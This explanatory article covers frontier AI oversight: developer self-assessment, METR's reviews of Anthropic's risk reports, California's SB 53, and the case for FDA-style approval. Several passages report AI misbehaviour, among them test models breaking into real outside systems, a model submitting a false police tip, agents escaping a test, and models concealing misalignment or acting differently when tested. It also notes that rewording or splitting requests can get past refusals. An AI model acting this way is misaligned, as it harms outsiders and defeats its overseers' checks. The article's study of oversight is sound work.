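# Public regulation and independent review of AI models before and after release

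## Who checks AI models, and at what point

Overseeing an AI model means testing it, judging whether the results are good enough and acting on that judgement, both before and after release. The companies that build the models do most of this work. Governments, private auditors and researchers at universities and nonprofit groups do some of it, usually with much less access and often with no power to hold a model back. The field is young. Britain opened what its government described as the first state-backed organisation for advanced AI safety in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared.

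### Frontier models and how they reach users

The debate is mostly about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, summarising a contract or planning a trip. A model's developer is the company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains it and decides on its release.

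Definitions of frontier AI vary by author and purpose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading companies, includes any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best on broad tests of ability. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026), a report by a largely Chinese group of experts with some foreign members, also defines the frontier by ability but sets no fixed threshold. It includes agents, which are AI systems that carry out many-step tasks with little human help. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had earlier defined frontier AI by danger, as highly capable models that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Anderljung and colleagues chose the word "could" because many of the checks they proposed would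 take place before anyone knew whether a model had such abilities.

A statute needs a threshold that a company can measure in advance. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The law counts later rounds of training towards that total and puts the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to its text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Computing power is easy to count but only loosely tied to what a model can do. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers now get part of their gains by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question. California's total does not include that computing. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definition of covered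 models.

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections in an artificial neural network. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps that file on servers it controls, and people send requests over the internet, through an app such as ChatGPT or an interface that other companies build into their own software. Anyone can download the file for an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.

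A developer that runs a model itself can monitor how people use it, change it or switch it off, but it cannot do this with copies that others have downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes open-weight models as valuable for research and business, particularly for people with few resources. It also notes that these models cannot be recalled, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use them where nobody is monitoring. If a check before release misses a problem in such a model, a later check cannot undo the release.

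### From training to updates

Training has two main parts. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, images and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers, alternating between training and testing until the model meets its specifications. The developer therefore has test results well before anyone outside has seen the model. Outside testers have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch, according to Brundage and colleagues.

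The developer then builds the model into a system. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web access. Testing the model alone can therefore give different results from testing the whole system.

A company's staff can use a new model before any customer gets it. Outsiders know least about this stage, and the law often treats it separately. In California, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, and it must publish a report on the model at that point. For internal use, large developers instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The public has no right to see these summaries under the state's public records law.

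Some models next go to selected partners. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, to roughly 50 organisations for defensive work and said it had no plan to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among them. In June the company added about 150 more, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026). By October security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, including a later version of Mythos. A staged rollout like this makes it less clear when "before release" ends. California's law, as worded, counts giving a model to partners for their own use as deployment, but not giving it to someone mainly for evaluation.

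Most models then go on general release, after which developers retrain them, change the software around them and adjust settings to save computing power. Brundage and colleagues found that developers often make such changes without first giving outside testers access to reassess the model. One provider switched testers to a weaker version without notice when its servers were overloaded. A test result can go out of date within days or weeks. California requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but large developers describe in their own policies how they decide what is substantial.

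Pre-release vetting means that someone other than the developer examines a model before it is released. Post-deployment monitoring means collecting evidence about a model once people are using it and acting on that evidence.

### Evaluations, red-teaming and safeguards

An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its protections hold. For example, evaluators can give an AI system real software and count how many of the security flaws it finds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the flaws.

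Red-teaming is more open-ended. Testers try to make the model fail or misbehave, as an attacker would. If the model refuses a request for help with a weapon, a tester might reword the request or split it into small steps that each look harmless, and both methods still sometimes work.

The refusal is a safeguard, a measure that keeps a model from causing harm that it is able to cause. Another common safeguard is a filter, separate software that reads the model's inputs and outputs and blocks harmful material.

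None of these methods can certify a model as harmless. A model may be capable of worse behaviour than testers find, and a more skilled tester, or one with more time, might have found it. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of Britain's testing body, states that its evaluations would not aim to designate any system as "safe".

### The four kinds of checker

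A developer's own staff run the most tests on its models. In self-assessment, the developer tests its own model, judges it and reports on it. This usually produces a safety framework and a system card. A safety framework is a published policy that sets out risk thresholds and the company's response when a model reaches them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A system card is a report released with a model that describes its tests, results and safeguards. Developers know their models best, but they also earn money from releasing them.

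A public body can test AI models, regulate them or do both. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, originally the AI Safety Institute) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models by agreement with developers. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Approval regulation is the strictest form of public control. It bars a company from selling a product until a public body has seen the required test evidence and permits the sale. The UK Government argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations that involve national security, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. Brundage and colleagues reply that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough people with the technical skill.

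A licensed private auditor is a firm or nonprofit that a government authorises to assess AI systems (an independent verification organization, or IVO, in American proposals). The arrangement is usually modelled on financial auditing, in which private accountants examine a company's books under rules set by public authorities.

Independent researchers work for neither a developer nor a regulator. They include academics and specialised nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research. A few outside evaluators, known as embedded assessors, have access similar to that of a company's own employees, but most researchers have only the access ordinary customers have.

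A tester with black-box access sends inputs and studies the outputs, as a customer could. White-box access also lets the tester examine the model's internal workings, including its weights. Access can also fall between the two, for example when the tester can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Access to training data, internal documents and interviews with staff is separate, and a tester can have the weights without any of these.

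The table gives the usual position of each checker. Much of the auditor's column describes proposals. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that audits as thorough as they had in mind did not yet exist.

| | Developer | Public body | Licensed private auditor | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | The developer | Law or government policy; voluntary testing also needs the developer's consent | Usually the developer, from among licence holders | The researcher, for public products; the developer, for deeper access |
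| Who pays? | The developer | Taxpayers | Usually the developer; proposed alternatives include insurers and an industry levy | Mostly philanthropy, sometimes the developer |
| What access does it get? | Complete | What the developer agrees to or the law compels; sometimes deeper than black-box | What the contract or licence provides; proposals call for non-public information | Mostly black-box |
| Can it demand evidence? | Yes, from its own staff | Only with a legal power; AISI and CAISI rely on agreement | Only if law or licence terms provide for it | No |
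| Can it stop a release? | Yes | Only with a legal power; AISI takes no release decisions | Only if the law makes a passed audit a condition of release | No |
| Must it publish? | In some places; California requires summaries of risk assessments | Depends on its mandate; public reports have been few | Depends on the licence; proposals favour a public summary and a fuller private report | No, and an access contract may restrict what it can publish |

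The same developer can face different publication rules in different places. California requires large developers to publish their risk summaries, including how far outside evaluators took part, while the EU's comparable rule requires them to disclose directly to regulators, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes.

### From 2023 to the spring of 2026

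In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a US Senate hearing that an American or global agency should license the most powerful AI systems and have the power to revoke those licences. IBM's Christina Montgomery disagreed at the same hearing and asked for rules on particular uses of AI instead of on the technology itself, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (O'Brien, 2023). Congress did not create the agency. Seven companies agreed to voluntary safeguards in July, as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS NewsHour, 2023) reported. Eight more joined in September and promised internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence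 Companies* (White House, 2023). That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, eight leading developers agreed to give several governments early access to their models, according to *National Institutions for AI Safety* (Center for AI Safety). Britain launched its AI safety institute at the summit and had begun testing models before release by February 2024. The United States set up an AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order and reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The Trump administration later renamed it CAISI, and observers expected its focus to shift from safety to speeding up AI. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53, a less demanding bill, a year later.

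Federal policy changed direction after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker remotely crash any machine running the system. The news alarmed officials in an administration that had until then tried to keep regulation to a minimum, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. In May CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for government testing of their models before and after public release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described this step as a sharp change of approach. On June 2 President Trump signed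 an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing before release.

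## How developers assess their own models

The June order left the main judgement about a new model with the company that built it. The developer sets a threshold for danger, tests the model against it, judges whether the safeguards are good enough, decides whether to go ahead and publishes an account of its reasoning. For example, Anthropic covered Claude Mythos 5, a later model in its Mythos line, in a 186-page risk report in August 2026. METR then reviewed parts of the report, using a version of it that the public has not seen.

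### The threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's safety framework since July 8, sets thresholds for four dangers. The first is help with known chemical and biological weapons, and the second is help with new ones. The third is sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily. The fourth is models that automate research, including AI research, which could bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

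Anthropic counts the research threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts the threshold as met if AI capabilities are improving at double the earlier rate, or if it expects them to, with automation as a plausible and substantial cause. The earlier rate is the fastest that Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the work.

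Doubling the rate of progress is a higher bar than it may sound. Suppose that in an ordinary year a company triples both the computing power it uses for training and the efficiency of its methods, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, it would make two years of progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Making every researcher twice as productive might fall well short of that, since twice the effort does not always bring twice the progress.

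Anthropic reworded this threshold in April and again in July. The July version excludes a case that staff had been debating, in which progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may well continue, and it wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway acceleration. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

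### Tests and safeguards

By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability were no longer very informative because its models had reached the top of the scale, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company had to rely on less direct evidence, such as how much of its work the models did and how much faster its research was going. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems.

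Indirect evidence of this sort is easy to get wrong. For its previous risk report, in February, Anthropic surveyed staff who used Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it based that on later evidence, including its own tests. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

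The developer must then judge whether its safeguards match what the model can do. Anthropic guards against weapons misuse with filters, access controls, red-teaming and rewards for outsiders who find ways past the filters. The August report disclosed that these filters had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed, and Anthropic revised its past risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result.

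Safeguards against the model itself are harder to judge, because a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, might hide those aims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes an eight-claim argument about Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that only Anthropic's staff could use. Anthropic argued that the models were unlikely to be good at causing harm unnoticed, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have escaped its checks. If such misalignment had escaped them, Anthropic thought its other protections were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The case for low risk therefore depends heavily on the first two claims described here. Anthropic acknowledged that these could fail if the models were better at concealment than it believed, or recognised more often than it believed that they were being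 tested. It raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

### The decision and the published account

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether an assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose directors, receive the decision afterwards. A risk report needs their approval only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks other companies already create.

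Anthropic publishes a system card with each model it releases and a risk report every three to six months. The risk report covers all its publicly available models, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. It must also explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic concludes between reports that a new internal model significantly raises the risk of sabotage or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

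Anthropic has built some checks into its risk assessments. At least 200 employees see the full risk report, staff can report breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its own procedures. An outside review of the report's substance is compulsory if the models have crossed the research threshold and the public version leaves out important evidence. The trust can also request one. But Anthropic itself decides whether the models have crossed the threshold. In August it judged that they had not, so an outside review was not compulsory, though it gave METR the report anyway.

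Other companies organise the work differently and can reorganise it at will. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

### What California makes compulsory

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews those assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also cover security, the response to serious incidents and the use of outside assessors. A company that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about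 catastrophic risk, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

The law requires a developer to describe how it will set thresholds and decide how much risk is acceptable, but leaves those decisions to the developer. The developer can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The attorney general could act against a developer that ignored a strict framework, but would have much weaker grounds for action if the framework were loose.

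This gives companies a reason to promise less in the document that binds them. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with its legal duties in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI similarly has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as applying relevant parts of its wider approach to "specific regulatory obligations". The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

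The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its voluntary policy and contains nothing binding on internal use. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, the duty to follow a published framework does little to constrain internal use, the stage outsiders know least about.

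### What METR found

METR published its first review of the August report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to the safeguards or to training meant to make models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

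The capabilities of AI models are rising quickly, so a finding that one model poses low risk because its capabilities are limited may not hold for the next model.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), gives a wide uncertainty range for this estimate, from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

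In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

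METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate, but it mattered because Anthropic had attached consequences to the number 2 and then told the public only which side of it the company was on, not how close it was.

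In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that it already had. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted evidence. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

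### Late disclosures

Developers can miss serious incidents when they assess their own models. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had put them online. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for such incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The set contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic disclosed on September 9. Anthropic therefore did not know about this break-in when it published its February risk report, which covered Opus 4.6. A wider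 search of some 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

In another case, in July, a much smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site's operators marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case in October, along with other unintended actions on real websites, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The harm was slight, but how soon the police learned what had happened depended on Anthropic.

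OpenAI introduced a voluntary incident-reporting scheme in September 2026. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, thinks voluntary channels are generally better for collecting near misses and other minor events, and that legal reporting requirements should cover clearly defined, more serious ones. Companies may well report more minor events through a voluntary channel because they have less to fear from using it, but the channel can't capture events they miss or prefer not to disclose. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety requirements after its own agents had broken out of a test. Those requirements included "clear incident-reporting rules".

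### Voluntary restraint

Developers sometimes slow down without being ordered to. Cotra noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the summer's incidents. On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

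The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The delay therefore seems to give everyone else almost no extra time, though the estimate doesn't measure how much good six weeks of extra safety work might do.

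Anthropic's policy did not require this pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version, from 2023, committed the company to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026 and now promises to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its leading competitors have strong safety measures. It argues that if only the careful companies stop, the least careful ones set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who is often sympathetic to the company, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions.

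### For and against self-assessment

There are good practical reasons for developers to assess their own models. They have the transcripts, the weights and the people who trained the model, and few outside bodies could have searched 481 million transcripts. Developers can also act on a bad result the same day. Anthropic has also published embarrassing information about itself. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several examples from the August report, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Amodei points to strict biological safeguards and the delayed release of Mythos as steps that cost the company money.

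The company whose revenue depends on a release also decides how much risk is acceptable, and it can change its own rules. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8. Some of the changes made the policy stricter, such as one that gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. But the policy gives outsiders no way to stop a change they think is wrong or a release they think is too dangerous. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that even METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company could not revoke.

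Cotra has a more basic objection. She thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, and that the public needs much more of the underlying evidence before it makes sense to discuss auditing. The 1.97 figure supports her view, since METR needed Anthropic's private numbers to find the problem.

A developer knows more about its model than outsiders do and has more access to it, so it makes sense for the developer to run most of the tests. That is a much weaker reason to let it make the final judgment about what the results mean, because it can show its evidence to someone else. Anthropic more or less accepts this, writing in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

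## How an approval requirement would work

An outside reviewer can find a developer's case for safety inadequate and still be unable to stop the release. Approval regulation would give a public body that power. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines it as compulsory tests combined with a veto that depends on their results. The regulator can veto earlier steps in development as well as the sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies can market new medicines, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, proposed an "FDA-like regulatory regime" for AI at the 2023 Senate hearing where Sam Altman asked for a licensing agency.

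Many rules that people loosely call licensing lack either the tests or the veto. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers report certain test results to the government, but it did not make release depend on them. A government can also require a fee or a form before a business enters a market, without requiring any tests. Carpenter and Ezell think tests and a veto reinforce each other. A regulator that must base its decision on test results has good reason to check how the company ran the tests, and the company has good reason to run them as the regulator asks because it needs approval.

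The veto also leads companies to test more, because regulators usually want more evidence than a company would need to convince itself. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, partly because of patents, so even a rich company needs to stay on good terms with the regulator that will review its next drug. AI developers might feel this pressure more strongly, since they replace their best models within months.

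### From a molecule to a model

A drug company tests a new molecule on animals and then on people. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials examine safety and effectiveness in patients. The company then submits an enormous application containing the results and manufacturing data, and the FDA bases its decision on it. By then the FDA has followed the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company.

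An approval requirement for AI would first have to specify when developers must seek approval. In the United States, every drug under study must have Investigational New Drug status, and its maker then needs further permission to market it. A drug that fails its trials poses little risk if it is never sold, but an AI model can do damage before release if staff use it carelessly or thieves copy its weights. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether, besides release, the obvious point for approval, a regulator should also approve large training runs, some later modifications, or the data centres where developers train and store models. A regulator deciding before training could judge only the developer's plans and security, because nobody would yet know what the model could do.

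The submission would probably look like a fuller version of the risk reports that Anthropic already writes, with test results, a description of the safeguards and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Making sure that nothing is missing would be harder. A drug trial is difficult to hide because hospitals, funders and outside statisticians know it is taking place, but people outside an AI company may not know that a test has happened. A regulator could require developers to register important tests before running them, so that it would notice more easily if a bad result were left out.

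The regulator and the developer would also have to agree on what the tests should measure. For drug trials, FDA staff and drug makers agree on these measures, called end points, in advance. Some end points are surrogates, such as tumour shrinkage, which doctors can observe long before they know whether patients live longer. Nearly every test for catastrophic risk from AI measures a surrogate. An evaluator can measure whether a model helps a novice with laboratory work, but not whether it would lead to an attack. Medical researchers can eventually check a surrogate against what happened to patients, but AI evaluators have no comparable record of catastrophes to check theirs against.

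An approval requirement would also need a deadline for the regulator's decision. The FDA generally aims to decide on a new molecule within ten months of accepting the application, or six if the drug has priority. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and was already reporting on the risks of Mythos 5 in August. A ten-month review would often end after the developer had moved on to another model, so an AI law would need a much shorter deadline. The law would have to specify what happens if the regulator misses it. If the model then counts as approved, a government could weaken the system by understaffing the regulator. If the model stays blocked, understaffing would delay every release.

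The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits when deciding whether to approve it. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of large technology companies, argues in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that an AI regulator should also ask for evidence of benefit, because developers' claims about it often go untested. This is difficult with a general-purpose model, which has no single use to test. For example, a model's ability to find software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. A regulator might therefore approve a model for some users and not others. Anthropic did something similar when it released Mythos Preview early to selected partners, though it chose the terms itself.

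Approval can come with conditions. The FDA can require label warnings, further trials and monitoring once a drug is on sale. An AI regulator might require a developer to keep certain filters running, restrict access to the most dangerous abilities or report particular incidents. These conditions can be hard to enforce. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

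The regulator would also have to decide which changes need a new approval. A drug molecule stays the same after approval, but developers retrain models, and other companies build software around them that can make them more capable. Reviewing every update would be unworkable, but reviewing only new models would let a developer make an approved model considerably more dangerous without another review. The regulator could instead approve a range of changes in advance and require a new review for any change outside that range, or whenever tests showed that the model had gained a dangerous ability. It would then depend on the developer to run those tests after each update.

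### A worked example

Whether a review is worth having depends on how many dangerous models it catches, how many safe ones it blocks and how bad the harm would be. The figures below are invented to show how these factors interact.

Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous and releasing it would cause harm worth 500. Every release, safe or dangerous, also brings benefits worth 20. A review costs 1 per model and wrongly blocks 10% of the safe ones, and a blocked model brings no benefits.

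| Average per model | No review | Review catches 70% of dangerous models | Review catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe models released | 0.99 × 20 = 19.80 | 0.99 × 0.9 × 20 = 17.82 | 0.99 × 0.9 × 20 = 17.82 |
| Dangerous models released | 0.01 × (20 − 500) = −4.80 | 0.01 × 0.3 × (20 − 500) = −1.44 | 0.01 × 0.6 × (20 − 500) = −2.88 |
| Cost of review | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Total | 15.00 | 15.38 | 13.94 |

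The better review is worth slightly more than releasing everything, but the weaker one is worth less. Reviewing a model loses 1 for the work itself and an average of 1.98 from wrongly blocking safe models, or 2.98 in all. A review that caught every dangerous model would prevent an average loss of 4.80 per model. The review therefore breaks even with releasing everything if it catches 2.98 ÷ 4.80, or about 62%, of the dangerous models.

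The 62% break-even point is very sensitive to the assumptions. If the harm were 5,000 instead of 500, a review that caught only 6% of dangerous models would be worthwhile. If the harm stayed at 500 but only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, even a perfect review would not be worthwhile. If developers of wrongly blocked models could correct the problem, resubmit and keep half the value, the break-even point would fall to about 41%.

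The example leaves out several things that would favour review. A developer that expects a strict review may fix a dangerous model before submitting it, or never build it, so the share of dangerous models could fall below one in 100. Everyone may also learn something from the tests that is useful for later models. The calculation treats a loss of 500 as equal to the gains from 25 ordinary releases, which makes sense if society can repair or compensate for the harm, but much less so if it could not recover.

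The example also omits the risk that people will be less careful with a model because a government has approved it. But the bigger problem is that nobody knows the true figures for AI. A regulator would have to decide without knowing whether one in 100 models was dangerous or one in 10,000, or how many of the dangerous ones its tests would catch.

### Why AI is a poor fit

One of Carpenter and Ezell's main arguments is that severe harms from AI are harder to anticipate than harms from drugs. The FDA knows many of the ways a drug can go wrong. Liver damage, for instance, is a familiar danger that doctors can measure, and trials involve enough patients to estimate how often it happens. Some severe harms from AI involve what economists call Knightian uncertainty, meaning that people can list the possible events but can't put probabilities on them. There may be others that nobody has thought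 of.

Red-teaming helps only in part, because testers tend to look for failures that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than in use, as Anthropic conceded in its case for Mythos 5. But Carpenter and Ezell also warn that the strictest possible response isn't justified just because someone can describe a route to the end of the world.

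They also question what the regulator would be approving. Drug researchers can pool results from thousands of patients because all of them took the same molecule. But two companies may use the same AI model with different instructions, tools and filters, so the regulator may learn little about one product from a problem in the other. The company that makes the riskiest changes may not be the one that trained the model. A regulator could require that company to get approval as well, but the company would often lack the staff for thorough testing and inside knowledge of how the original developer built the model.

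An AI model can also harm people who never chose to use it. With most drugs, the patient bears most of the risk. But if someone uses a model to help attack a hospital's computers, the victims may live in a country whose government had refused to approve that model. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common international rules would matter far more for AI than they do for medicines. A national regulator could still keep its own companies from releasing a dangerous model, but it would have much less control over what reached its population from abroad.

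Finally, the FDA relies on many other institutions. Doctors decide whether to prescribe a drug and insurers decide whether to pay for it, and either can refuse if they think the regulator was too lenient. An AI regulator would have few such institutions to rely on. It would also start with much less information than a bank regulator, which sees hundreds of figures on each bank every quarter. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

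Carpenter and Ezell consider the most serious obstacles to be enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, but they do not think either is permanent. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that a regulator could probably detect it through the companies that supply the computers. The cost also keeps the number of developers small, which makes them easier to supervise.

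The FDA gained its veto over drugs gradually. A 1906 law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale. From 1938, companies had to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug, and from 1962 they also had to prove that it worked. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulation could develop in a similar way, with governments using registration and reporting rules to learn how to define the product and which tests to trust. In an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Carpenter suggested that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which would make experiments with them less risky.

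Congress passed the 1938 law only after a medicine called sulfanilamide elixir poisoned more than a hundred people, and the 1962 law only after thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Regulators can learn gradually in this way if the early disasters are small enough. Carpenter and Ezell accept that the worst risks from AI may not allow this, and that such risks could call for stricter rules from the start. But the case for a veto is strongest for the dangers that regulators are least able to measure, and Carpenter and Ezell don't resolve this conflict.

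The AI Now Institute would avoid part of the difficulty by applying FDA-style approval mainly to particular uses of AI. A regulator can test whether a program that screens job applicants works and treats them fairly. For general-purpose models, the institute wants clear documentation as a minimum and suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system. Approving particular uses would be more practical, but someone with access to a general-purpose model could still use it to find flaws in a power company's software without needing an approved product.

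### Delay, entry and incumbents

The objection with the most political weight is that approval would slow down useful technology. The policy writers Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, quoted by the AI Now Institute, called AI licensing a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Delay does make approval harder to justify. If waiting for a decision reduced the value of each approved release in the worked example from 20 to 19, the review would have to catch about 81% of dangerous models to break even, up from 62%. Regulators may also be too cautious, because the public can see the harm from a product that was wrongly approved but rarely notices the good that a blocked product would have done.

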